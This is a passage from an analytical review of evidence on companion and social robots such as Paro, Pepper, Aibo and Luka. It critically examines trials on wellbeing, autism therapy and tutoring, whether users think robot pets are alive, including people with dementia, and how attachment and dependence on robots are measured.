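More trials would reduce SE, but they would not reduce τ if the settings really differ. All seven prediction intervals in the table include zero. The interval for stress and pain is so wide partly because the average combines children having needles inserted with older people in long-term distress, which also makes that average hard to interpret.

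The significant result is also fragile. Kim and Jeon recalculated it six times, leaving out a different trial each time, and it stayed significant in only one of the recalculations. In one of the six trials, by Petersen and colleagues in the United States, the table appears to show anxiety and depression scores rising in the Paro group, but the conclusion describes stress and anxiety falling. Kim and Jeon treated the changes as improvements. Without that trial the average is 0.40, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.91.

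The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for all other outcomes. No trial had a low risk of bias, since people always know whether they have a robot. The review contains some errors, such as attributing the Australian trial's agitation figures to a Hong Kong trial, but as far as I can see, correcting them would not make the evidence stronger.

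### Why an earlier review was more favourable

*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 studies and found a seemingly opposite result: robots significantly reduced agitation and anxiety but not neuropsychiatric symptoms.

The two reviews estimated similar effects on agitation, 0.36 in Fan and colleagues and 0.32 in Kim and Jeon. They differed mostly in how much uncertainty they attached to the estimate. Fan and colleagues used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, because their four trials showed no measurable variation. Kim and Jeon allowed for variation between settings and used a correction for small numbers of trials. With four trials, that correction multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. Kim and Jeon's interval was −0.07 to 0.71. With the usual multiplier,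 it would have been about 0.08 to 0.56, which is statistically significant. I think Kim and Jeon were right to be cautious, because four small trials provide little evidence of how much settings vary.

The reviews also grouped the measurements differently. Kim and Jeon's neuropsychiatric category includes agitation scores from the Australian trial and a Norwegian one, and anxiety scores from Petersen and colleagues. Fan and colleagues kept agitation and anxiety separate. Both reviews may therefore be reporting part of the same modest effect under different names. The anxiety result in the 2025 review rests on only two trials with 102 participants, including the trial by Petersen and colleagues.

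Neither average isolates the effect of the robotics. Fan and colleagues included only comparisons with standard care, and Kim and Jeon used the Australian trial's comparison of Paro with usual care. Most of the benefit in both reviews could come from having a visitor and something to hold.

Romeo, Conti and Di Nuovo (2025) reviewed 16 earlier reviews in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*. They found the most consistent benefits in emotional response and social interaction, with mixed or no effects on agitation, depression, cognition and quality of life. They counted how many results pointed in each direction but ignored their size, so we can't tell from this review how large the benefits are. The pattern fits the Australian finding that Paro is better at getting people's attention than at relieving their symptoms.

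### Pepper in care homes

The CARESSES project tested whether Pepper could help older people more if it was programmed with information about their culture. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of the robot. One started with information about English, Indian or Japanese culture, matched to the resident. It might greet an English resident with a wave and bring up football. The other started with only general information and might bow to the same person and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions adjusted to the resident's answers. Residents in England and Japan spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with one version or the other, and a third group had no robot.

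Only 33 people completed the trial. On a scale of emotional wellbeing from 0 to 100, the group with the culturally informed Pepper rose from 83.0 to 89.3, while the group with no robot fell from 82.8 to 67.6. The difference was significant, but about 70 percent of it came from the fall in the group without a robot. Two weeks of ordinary care should not normally make people feel so much worse. The researchers suggest that some residents may have been disappointed to see others get a robot. If so, that disappointment accounts for part of the robot's apparent benefit. The group without a robot had only ten people, so a bad two weeks for a few of them could also explain the fall.

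The score for the group with the less informed Pepper hardly changed, going from 74.2 to 74.9. Loneliness fell slightly in both robot groups and rose slightly in the third, but these differences were not significant. BBC Science Focus's *'Culturally competent' robot improves mental health in the elderly* nevertheless reported a "small but positive impact" on loneliness.

### Companions at home

Jibo, ElliQ, Moxie and Aibo were sold mainly for use at home, but there is very little trial evidence from homes. Only two of Kim and Jeon's 34 reports come from a home or community setting.

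The best-known figure for ElliQ came from New York State's Office for the Aging, which supplied the robot to older residents and in 2023 announced a 95 percent reduction in loneliness. The figure is more likely to be the share of users who said that ElliQ had helped them than a fall in a standard loneliness score. On the scale that the CARESSES researchers used, scores run from 8 to 32, so even a drop from the worst possible score to the best would be only 75 percent. The share of users who felt helped is still worth knowing, since people who disliked the robot would presumably have said so or sent it back.

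The survey doesn't show how much ElliQ reduced loneliness, because it had no comparison group. People often sign up for help when they feel at their worst and then improve anyway. Someone who receives a free robot may also get calls and visits from the agency that supplied it. People who gave up on the robot are less likely to answer a survey about it. A trial could address most of these problems by giving half the applicants ElliQ right away and the other half a simpler device, such as a smart speaker, with the same human support.

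The evidence for Jibo as a wellbeing coach has the same weakness. Jeong, Alghowinem and colleagues (2020), in *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing*, placed the robot in the dormitory rooms of 35 students. It led daily exercises from positive psychology, which focuses on building on what goes well in people's lives, and also gave weather forecasts and reminders. The students' wellbeing, mood and readiness to change improved over the study. But there was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the robot rather than from the exercises, which a phone could also deliver, or from the ordinary ups and downs of a term. Breazeal, who founded the company that made Jibo, was one of the researchers.

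### Children with autism

Robots have a plausible advantage in autism therapy because they can repeat a simple gesture many times without variation. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of therapy for imitation, taking turns and joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had twelve sessions in a clinic. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler set-up suitable for schools or homes.

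In both trials, children who worked with a robot did as well as children in standard treatment. In the first trial they were also more engaged, which The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) describes as more smiling and eye contact. A therapist supervised the robot sessions, according to Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, so the trials tested a robot as a tool for therapists, not as a replacement for them.

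Equal results are good news only if the standard treatment works. Neither trial had an untreated group, as the researchers cautioned. Children this age develop quickly, so both groups would have improved by about the same amount even if neither treatment had done anything.

Physician's Weekly reports on a Dutch trial in which 73 children received an established therapy, the same therapy with a robot, or their usual treatment. The groups did not differ significantly straight afterwards. However, a trial with about 25 children in each group can reliably detect only a large effect, of around 0.8 standard deviations. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) describes another trial, in which children in the robot group improved more than those who had a comparable programme from a human therapist.

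Kim and Jeon's average for social and communication skills reflects this disagreement. It is a respectable 0.45, but it comes from only 151 children and its confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.42. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati reviewed 304 studies from 2001 to 2024 and found that evidence of benefits that last or carry over to other situations is still limited. That is the main gap, since parents want a child to take turns with other children, and taking turns with a robot is only useful if it helps the child do that.

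### Robots as classroom tutors

Research on tutoring looks more encouraging, although the results, as with Paro, depend heavily on what the robot is compared with. *Social Robots for Education* (Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018) reviewed experiments with robot tutors and found an average effect size on learning of about 0.7, close to that of human tutoring.

*Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (Vogt, van den Berghe and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that taught English words to Dutch children of about five over seven lessons. Some children had a Nao robot and a tablet, and others had only the tablet. A control group danced with the robot and had no English lessons. The children who had lessons learned more words than the control group, but those with the robot learned no more than those with only the tablet. Even in the robot's lessons, children did the exercises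 on the tablet, because speech recognition did not work reliably for children so young.

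## What did users think the robot was?

An owner can say that a robot dog is a machine, scold it for ignoring a command, and expect it to be lonely while the family is away. What people say a robot is, how they treat it and what they expect it to feel often conflict, even in the same person. Researchers use one word for all of this, anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A report that owners "anthropomorphise" a robot may therefore mean only that they call it "he".

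The difference matters in practice because someone who believes a robot cat is hungry may get up to feed it, while saying good morning to it out of habit is harmless.

### What Aibo owners wrote to each other

Some of the best evidence about adults comes from online forums where owners of Aibo, Sony's first robot dog, discussed their robots without a researcher prompting them. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman studied 6,438 of these postings in *Hardware companions?* (2003). Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, report that the postings came from 182 owners, an average of about 35 each.

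Of these owners, 75 percent wrote about Aibo as a technology and 49 percent wrote about it as lifelike. Sixty percent credited it with mental states, and 59 percent described some social rapport with it. At least 35 percent must have both written about Aibo as a technology and credited it with mental states, since 75 + 60 − 100 = 35. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) quotes one owner who was fascinated by the technology at first but later came to care about the dog, named Spaz, "as a pal, not as a cool piece of technology".

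Few owners thought that Aibo had moral standing, meaning that people owed it something for its own sake or could hold it responsible for what it did. The 2012 summary reports that 12 percent of postings included a statement that Aibo had rights, deserved respect or care, or could be blamed, though its other figures are shares of members. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* reported that fewer than 10 percent of owners who shared their feelings thought Aibo had rights or could be blamed. On either count, many owners who wrote about Aibo's mind did not say that it mattered morally.

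Perhaps the owners did not mean their talk of feelings literally, since anyone who really thought a dog could suffer would normally object to hurting it. But people discussing batteries and new tricks have little reason to bring up rights, even if they believe Aibo has them, so the 12 percent who did is a minimum. The 75 percent who called Aibo a technology is also a minimum, because the others presumably knew that Sony had made it.

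Forums also attract enthusiasts. An owner who lost interest in Aibo after a month is unlikely to have written 35 postings about it. *Anthropomorphic Language in Online Forums about Roomba, AIBO and the iPad* partly addresses this bias by comparing 750 postings from forums about three products, all of which have enthusiasts. In an early count, about 56 percent of the language in the Aibo forum was anthropomorphic, against 11 percent for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and 2 percent for the iPad. Enthusiasm for gadgets cannot explain a gap that large. The gap may still partly reflect who buys each product, since people who choose a robot dog already want a pet.

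The words people use for a robot are weak evidence of what they believe about it. In the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), Kahn said of Aibo that "he doesn't really care about you", calling it "he" even while denying that it had feelings.

### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

Researchers can ask children questions that forum members never raised, and watch what the children do while they answer. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues reported an experiment with 80 children aged from nearly three to just over six. They published the results in 2004 and a fuller account in 2006. Each child spent part of a 45-minute session with an Aibo and part with a soft toy dog of about the same size, and half the children met the toy first.

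An interviewer questioned each child during play. The interviewer asked some children about the dog's body and mind, such as whether it would eat a biscuit or could feel happy, and asked others about friendship and morality, such as whether it was OK to hit the dog. The interviewer also asked all the children whether each dog was alive and whether it could die.

Children gave almost the same answers about both dogs. On average, 25 percent treated Aibo as alive and 20 percent treated the soft toy that way. 66 percent attributed mental states to Aibo and 64 percent to the soft toy, while 63 percent attributed moral standing to Aibo and 67 percent to the soft toy. Judging by the interviews alone, Aibo's motors and sensors made no difference to what children thought it was.

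Their behaviour was very different, as the researchers' counts from the video recordings show.

| What the children did | Times with Aibo | Times with the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get a response, such as offering a ball and saying "Kick it!" | 683 | 180 |
| Showed affection, such as petting or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Explored it, such as inspecting it or moving its legs | 221 | 150 |
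| Startled or moved away warily | 143 | 1 |
| Mistreated it, such as hitting or throwing it | 39 | 184 |
| Moved it or spoke for it, as with a puppet | 20 | 207 |

Every difference except the one for affection was statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues argued that children could not simply have been pretending about Aibo as they did about the soft toy. A child who flinched when Aibo stood up, for example, seemed to believe it might be a threat.

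The flinching shows less than that, because people also flinch from a jack-in-the-box. A child has to hop a soft toy across the floor, whereas Aibo walks by itself. Soft toys are also tempting to squash, while Aibo was hard, cost at least $1,000 and belonged to the adults in the room. A clockwork dog that moved without responding would have been a useful active control, like the disabled seal in the Australian trial of Paro. Without one, the experiment shows that children expected Aibo to respond to them, but not that they expected it to have feelings.

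### A robot dog and a living dog

Gail Melson and her colleagues had 72 children aged 7 to 15 play with Aibo and with a real dog, an Australian Shepherd, for 45 minutes each (Jarrett, 2009, *What do children make of robot dogs?*). The children clearly saw the real dog as more alive, and they prodded Aibo and picked it up as if it were an object. But more than 80 percent spoke to it and gave it commands as often as they did the real dog. Nearly half petted it gently at least once, even though it was hard.

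The children's statements about Aibo were just as mixed. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, report that 21 percent of the children said it was alive, 74 percent said it could have feelings and 83 percent said it could be their friend. So at least 53 percent said it could have feelings but did not say it was alive. Older children tended to see Aibo as less real, but these answers did not differ significantly with age.

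Ninety percent also said it would not be all right to destroy Aibo. This does not necessarily show strong moral concern, since most people would say the same of an expensive computer because destroying it would be a waste. Kahn and his co-authors made this objection in 2012. It also applies to the overall scores for moral standing, which were 76 percent for Aibo and 86 percent for the living dog, since two of the five questions were about throwing the dog away or destroying it. The gap between these scores and the forum's 12 percent may come largely from the method, because the children had to answer a direct question about right and wrong and the owners did not.

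A 2012 experiment studied how 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 judged the treatment of Robovie, a humanoid research robot that was never a consumer product. After 15 minutes of talk and games, an adult interrupted Robovie's turn and put it in a closet while it protested that it was scared. The researchers then asked the children whether it was all right to put Robovie in the closet, and whether it would be all right to do the same to a person or a broom. All the children said it was all right for a broom, 98 percent said it was not all right for a person, and 54 percent said it was not all right for Robovie.

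The researchers counted an answer as moral reasoning only if the child also gave a reason such as fairness or harm and thought the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time. Thirty-one percent met this standard for Robovie, compared with 74 percent for the person. Yet only 14 percent said a person could not own Robovie, and 11 percent said a person could not sell it. Many children apparently thought people could own Robovie but should still treat it fairly, which is roughly how people think about pets.

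Robovie may have prompted some of these answers, because it had just told the children that its feelings were hurt. A hidden operator was controlling it, which made it seem more capable than any robot on sale. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that someone at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81 percent disagreed. Their answers show how children respond to a robot that talks convincingly about its feelings, which an Aibo could not do.

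### Neither alive nor not alive

Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues proposed that such robots belong to a new ontological category, or basic kind of thing. They said that asking whether Aibo is alive is like showing people an orange object and asking whether it is red or yellow. Orange has something of both, but we see it as a colour in its own right. Kahn and other researchers set out the idea more formally in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011).

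In the Robovie interviews, 14 percent of the children said the robot was a living being and 48 percent said it was not. The other 38 percent would not choose, and one of them called it "half living, half not". Jacqueline Kory Westlund, who studied several hundred children with robots, similarly writes in the MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends* that they saw a robot as something like a person and something like a computer, but not really either. In one preschool, just after her team had shown the children how a person controlled the robot and supplied its voice, a boy asked to teach it to make a paper aeroplane. Kory Westlund asked whether he meant he wanted to teach her, and he said no, he meant the robot.

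Severson and Carlson give two conditions for establishing a new category. Children's answers would have to cut across the usual division between living and non-living things, which they do. The answers would also have to be sincere, which is much less certain because about two-thirds of children aged three to seven engage in imaginary play, including giving toys a personality. But children normally invent a toy's personality, whereas Aibo comes with one, so playing with it may involve less pretending.

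The soft toy is a problem for the proposal. As with Aibo, few preschoolers called it alive, but about two-thirds said it had mental states. Nobody thinks stuffed dogs are a new kind of being, so if pretence can produce this pattern for a toy, the pattern alone cannot show that children have a new category for robots. Older children's refusal to call Robovie either living or non-living is better evidence, because they could easily have answered "no".

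Another requirement is that the beliefs should survive as children grow up, and the results on this conflict. In the Robovie study, 43 percent of 15-year-olds said that the robot had feelings, compared with 67 percent of 9-year-olds and 70 percent of 12-year-olds. Severson and Carlson cite an older study in which the younger children were more sceptical. Five-year-olds said that robots had no brains, while children of 7 and 11 said that a robot had a different kind of brain from a person's. Severson and Carlson also cite evidence that children with more experience of robots are less likely to call one alive but more likely to call it intelligent in its own way.

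Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon (2004), in *Dogs or Robots*, found that adults saw Aibo as more like a machine than a dog. Children did not accept this even when the researchers showed them the features that define a robot. But adults can be sure that something is a machine and still treat it socially. In experiments that Severson and Carlson describe, adults gave a computer tutor more polite feedback when the computer asked for it than when they filled in a paper form. The same people said it was inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Some researchers call this a mindless habit and others think people knowingly act as if the computer were a person, but neither explanation requires people to have a false belief about the computer.

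### When people with dementia take the robot for an animal

Some people with dementia seem to believe that a robot pet is a live animal. The evidence comes mostly from robot cats and dogs that cost little more than $100 and look like ordinary pets. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* (Koh, Ang and Casey, 2021) cites a study in which most older people preferred one of these pets and none chose Paro, the roboticists' favourite. The pets' realism is part of their appeal, but it probably also makes them easier to mistake for live animals, so figures for them may not apply to Paro.

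In two of the nine studies in their review, nursing-home staff reported that residents had taken the robot for a live animal. These two studies had 11 and 33 participants, and the review does not give the number who made the mistake. It may also have happened in the other seven studies, since researchers may not have looked for it or thought it worth reporting.

Koh, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *The Usability and Impact of a Low-Cost Pet Robot for Older Adults*, analysed 1,327 online customer reviews of a robot cat. They placed 70 of these, or about 5 percent, in a category called "treating the robot cat as if it were real". This figure doesn't show how many users were mistaken, because relatives wrote most of the reviews and only 22 reviewers said that they used the cat themselves. The category also covers how people treated the cat more than what they believed about it. In one example,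 a family promised an anxious mother that they would try to get her cat fixed, but she may have known that it was a machine. Another reviewer was not sure whether a grandfather with dementia knew that the cat wasn't real.

Asking residents what they think the robot is would not reliably show what they believe. A person with advanced dementia may not understand the question, may agree with whatever it seems to suggest, or may give a different answer an hour later. Staff and relatives therefore infer beliefs from what the person says and does, but a resident who asks a robot cat whether it is hungry may be pretending.

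Behavior that involves effort, sacrifice or distress is better evidence, because people rarely go to such lengths or suffer so much for a game. One resident asked for a cage and collar for the robot and became frustrated at having to look after it. Others refused a robot cat because they did not want the responsibility. A woman in the customer reviews cried for hours because she thought her robot cat had died, when somebody had switched it off.

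Persson, Thunman and colleagues spent about 100 hours in five Swedish care homes for *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (2024). Residents treated robot cats and dogs as living, as objects, or as something in between. Some enjoyed an animal they knew was fake, and others were afraid of one they thought was real. Observation like this can show how a belief develops during a conversation, but not how common it is.

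Care workers often avoided saying what the robot was. One worker showed a robot cat to a resident called Elisabeth, who asked whether it was alive. The worker let her stroke it and decide for herself. Elisabeth then asked whether it would pee indoors. The worker said the cat did not, and later added that it did not eat. Both answers were true, but neither told her the cat was a robot, and she kept talking to it as if it were an animal.

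This approach let residents leave the question open if they wished. But *Sociology of emotion and affect*, an editorial about the Swedish research, notes that some residents became angry because they felt manipulated into playing with a fake animal.

In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) found that most of the 22 nursing-home staff and managers they interviewed in Ireland supported going along with a resident's belief that the pet is a real animal. Only seven had used robot pets with residents, so many were describing what they expected to do. One worker wanted to introduce the pet as a robot from the start, because a resident who never saw it eat or drink might become distressed. The 2021 review gives similar advice. In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, professionals interviewed by Wangmo,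 Lipps and colleagues (2019) disagreed about whether leaving the mistake uncorrected is deception, which is a separate question from whether it is safe.

In one of the Irish homes, a resident who could not walk safely on her own kept getting up to fetch milk from the kitchen for her robot pet, and grew irritated when staff stopped her.

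## How attached and how dependent did users become?

The nursing-home resident who kept fetching milk for her robot pet plainly cared about it, but that alone doesn't show that she was attached to that particular robot or depended on it. Researchers have often asked people how fond they are of a robot but have seldom checked how that fondness affects their lives.

### How researchers measure attachment

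Researchers usually measure attachment to robots with a questionnaire. Several have adapted the Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale, in which people rate 23 statements about a pet from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Others have borrowed a romantic-love inventory or a scale for rapport in customer service. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) draws on a review of 30 studies of attachment to robots, all of which used subjective measures like these. Sixteen of the studies lasted less than a day and only five ran for two months or longer, so most were too short to distinguish attachment from a good first impression.

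Researchers can also remove the robot and observe how users react, but any distress may not come from attachment to the robot itself. *Living with a robot at home* quotes a Canadian resident who said, after researchers removed a robot, "I have a friend and he left." He had used the robot to see people on video calls, and may have missed the callers more than the robot. Another resident, who also used it to see his family, expected to manage perfectly well without it because he had a phone next to his bed.

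A third sign of attachment is that some owners paid independent repairers to keep their own dogs running after Sony stopped repairing the first Aibos. Khan and Blagrove treat this as the one published case that explicitly shows people preferring a particular robot to others of its kind, and say that owners chose repair over newer models. But Sony sold no new robot dog between 2006 and 2018, so for several of those years the only alternatives to paying for repairs were to find another ageing Aibo or do without.

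### What the 2026 procedure requires

Khan and Blagrove published their procedure in September 2026 to stop researchers from using "attachment" for any warm feeling towards a machine. They start from the work of Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who studied infants and their parents. Ainsworth held that an affectional bond is lasting, emotionally important and directed at one individual whom nobody else can replace. The person tries to stay close to that individual and is distressed by separation. The bond is an attachment only if it also provides security, which means that the person turns to that individual when frightened or exhausted (a "safe haven") and explores more confidently when they are near (a "secure base").

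Applied to a robot, this gives researchers four things to find out:

1. Is there a lasting tie? The evidence must come from after the novelty has worn off, which takes at least a few weeks, and must include distress at a real interruption.
2. Does the person prefer this robot to a matching one with which they have no history?
3. Does this robot change the person's physical state, for example by reducing a stress response?
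4. Does the person seek out this robot under stress, or explore more when it is available?

A relationship counts as an attachment only if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are yes. If the answers to 1, 2 and 3 are yes, it counts as a weaker "affective social bond", in which the robot affects the person's body but is not a source of security.

| Classification | What the evidence shows | Published example |
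|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Lasting tie, preference for this robot, security | None |
| Affective social bond | Lasting tie, preference for this robot, physical effect | None |
| Affiliative preference | Lasting tie, preference for this robot | Owners who paid to repair old Aibos |
| Affectional tie | Lasting tie only | Families who kept a reading robot for four years |
| Non-specific regulation | Physical effect, perhaps from any such robot | Care-home residents who shared two Paros |
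| No relationship to classify | No lasting tie shown | Single laboratory sessions |

The two rows are empty mostly because nobody has run the tests. To test whether a robot acts as a secure base for its owner, Khan and Blagrove suggest timing how long people persist at an unsolvable puzzle. If it does, owners should persist longer with their own robot nearby than when alone, but a matching robot they have never met should make no difference.

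A study by Nozawa and colleagues, who placed robots in family homes for seven days, has come closest to testing whether a robot can serve as a safe haven. Children touched the robot more during a staged separation. But each family had only one robot, so the children might have responded the same way to any robot, or to a soft object such as a cushion.

One part of the procedure is open to dispute. Khan and Blagrove hold that if an engineer copied an Aibo's memories of its owner into a second, identical dog, an owner loyal to a particular robot should still prefer the first. An owner who was loyal to the memories instead would fail this test, but that seems an equally reasonable way to be loyal to a character that can move between bodies.

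The strict standard will also be hard to apply to the people most of these robots were made for, because proving attachment means causing distress. Khan and Blagrove advise against staging separations for children or care-home residents. Many more owners would count as attached by the everyday standard of seeking a robot's company and missing it when it is gone.

### Half an hour a week with a robot dog

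*Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) describes a trial in which Aibo did surprisingly well on a pet questionnaire. Some residents had weekly half-hour visits from a living dog, others had the same visits from Aibo, and the rest had neither. All the participants were lonely and had no marked cognitive impairment, so they could answer for themselves better than the people with dementia who took part in most trials of Paro.

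Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008) reports that after seven weeks, residents visited by either the dog or the robot felt less lonely than those who received no visits, with no statistical difference between the dog and robot groups. Residents also reported high attachment to both. *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness* gives average general attachment scores of 23.1 for Aibo and 25.5 for the dog.

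With 12 people in the Aibo group and 13 in the dog group, the absence of a significant difference doesn't mean that the two were equal. If the margins published with these scores are standard errors, as the pattern of significant results implies, the uncertainty in the gap is:

standard error of the gap = √(1.6² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.1

The true gap could then be anything from 2 points in Aibo's favour to 7 points in the dog's. The dog also scored higher on the other two parts of the scale, but only the difference on animal rights and welfare was significant.

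Residents had spent about three and a half hours with the Aibo when they filled in the questionnaire. They may well have looked forward to its visits, but a high score after so little contact suggests that the scale measures liking at least as much as attachment. The researchers did not offer residents a different Aibo or record how they felt when the visits ended.

Banks and colleagues also found that attachment scores did not correlate with changes in loneliness, and concluded that attachment was not the reason the visits helped. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. With 12 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. If the conclusion is right, a robot could relieve loneliness without its maker encouraging people to bond with it.

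The finding on loneliness is also uncertain. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined this trial with the Auckland trial of Paro, and the average effect was −0.51, with a confidence interval from −1.24 to 0.22, which includes zero. Reviews also disagree about this trial's design and size. One describes it as a randomised trial with 38 residents, while *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* lists it as non-randomised with 42.

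In a newer experiment, students reported stronger attachment to living dogs than to the current Aibo and rated the dogs as better company. Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, had 19 female students spend twelve sessions with a Labrador over one month and twelve with an Aibo over another, in random order. Because every student met both, differences between students could not obscure the comparison. The students' oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, rose during sessions with the dogs and fell during sessions with Aibo.

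Lonely nursing-home residents may welcome any visitor more than these students did. The researchers also reset each Aibo before its student first met it, so the students knew only a very young version of a robot that takes years to mature. Still, the study suggests that people don't bond with a robot dog as they do with a real one, at least within a month, and it is better evidence on that question than the 2008 trial.

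### Keeping a robot and using it

Month-long visits cannot show how people feel about a robot that lives with them. In *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022) had older adults host a robot at home for between one and twelve months. Ostrowski's (2021) account of the wider project identifies the robot as Jibo. The researchers combined usage records with interviews a month into the stay. They discuss the novelty effect and list factors that encouraged or discouraged use, including the robot's persona, its movement, its habit of speaking first, whether it met expectations, and feelings of guilt.

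Guilt makes it harder to infer affection from how much people use a robot. Someone who talks to a robot because ignoring it feels rude will look the same in the records as someone who enjoys its company. Guilt can also reduce use if a person who feels bad about neglecting the robot puts it out of sight.

The home study was part of a year-long design project with 28 volunteers aged 70 to 94. *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (2024) reports that they were more willing to accept practical functions such as reminders and scheduling than functions that monitored them or shared sensitive information. They saw some promise in help with emotional wellness, but had doubts about privacy and how natural the interaction would be. They did not mainly want a friend, even though people who spend a year designing a robot are probably more interested in robots than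 most.

Children may form longer-lasting ties. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to Toronto-area families who had bought Luka, a small robot that recognises picture books and reads them aloud. Twenty families with children aged three to six had taken part in a six-month study in 2021, and the researchers reached 19 of them four years later. The children had outgrown the robot's lessons, but 18 families still had it, and the other had given it to a cousin's child.

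Twelve of the 19 families described an emotional attachment to their Luka robot, and eight children called it something like a friend or a member of the family. When one family let the battery run out, their nine-year-old son cried that they had killed it, and calmed down once it restarted. An eight-year-old who was afraid of the dark took her Luka to her room so that it felt as if someone was there. She seems to have used the robot as a safe haven, although a night-light or an old teddy bear might have worked as well.

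Families kept Luka even though, by their own estimates, they used it much less after the first year and their use stayed low. One girl kept hers on a shelf with her storybooks and special toys, and said, "I like knowing they're there." Eleven families valued the robot as a reminder of early childhood or of learning to read. One parent compared throwing it out to throwing away a gift, and said this was not because the family thought it was alive.

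Khan and Blagrove classify these families as having an affectional tie. This is slightly generous, because their own criteria require distress at a real interruption and they note that none occurred. The boy whose robot lost power is arguably an example of such distress, but he was one of 19 children.

### The people who stopped

Other researchers found that people often gave up on home robots. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked why people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, and useful for them to keep using it. Many robots never reach the last stage of acceptance, which De Graaf and her colleagues call "identification", when a robot has become part of the household's life and even a personal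 or social presence in it.

Randall and Bennett put Paro in the homes of ten older adults with depression for a month and found that companionship was not enough to keep many of them using it. Participants without pets used it significantly more. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families soon lost interest in a robot's jokes and dances but kept using its main activities for longer. They still thought the jokes had been useful, because they had helped the children feel connected to the robot and get into a routine.

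Use does not always fall to zero. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, people talked to their robot less after the first week, but the amount seemed to level off. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. After 18 months with a small talking robot, four wanted to keep using it, though their scores on standard psychological scales had not consistently improved.

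These results conflict less than they seem to, because the findings depend on when researchers collect data and which users they include. Suppose 100 households receive the same robot. All of them play with it in the first week, 30 still use it after six months, and 25 of those 30 say they would miss it. A study that ends in the first week would find every household engaged. At six months, a survey of current users would find 83 percent attached, while a survey of all 100 households might find only 25 percent.

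Novelty inflates the first figure, and the selection of enthusiasts inflates the second. The Luka study avoided one form of selection by tracing nearly everyone who had taken part in 2021, but all of those families had bought the robot and then volunteered to be studied. Studies that give robots away have the opposite bias. Someone who accepts a free robot from a researcher may never have wanted one, so a high rate of abandonment in these studies is weak evidence about people who spend $3,000 on a robot dog.

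Researchers also differ in what they measure. A Luka that has sat on a shelf for months looks abandoned in usage records, even though its owners may describe it in an interview as a member of the family. Studying attachment therefore requires both kinds of evidence.

### When a person depends on a robot

None of this establishes dependence, since people can treasure a robot without letting it interfere with their lives. The "people substituting" part of the pet questionnaire, on which Aibo averaged 13.4 and the living dog 16.5, measures what people feel about the animal, not how often they see their friends. The visits, at half an hour once a week, were also too short and infrequent to do much harm to anyone's social life.

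*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright's study of robots in a Japanese nursing home, describes the clearest case. One resident became so attached to Paro, a robot seal, that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. She may have missed meals and sleep as a result, or staff may simply have let her keep the seal with her. Her case shows that dependence can happen, but not how often it does.

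Some people assume that unhealthy dependency on social robots is common. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset by Moxie's shutdown, then asked whether a company should have to keep such a robot running after it closes. Some opponents said that doing so risked unhealthy emotional dependency. Their answers are evidence of public opinion, not of how dependent users became. The children's distress is a sign of attachment, but they could have been upset whether or not the robot had been harming them.

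Khan and Blagrove use "dependency" in a different, physical sense, to mean that a person's body may come to rely on a companion to stay calm and be strained by losing it. The person might not notice this until the companion has gone, and neither a mood questionnaire nor a record of use would detect it. The idea is plausible because it draws on research into close relationships between people and between animals, but there is almost no evidence yet on whether a particular robot can have this effect. Khan and Blagrove accept that such a dependency could be benign.

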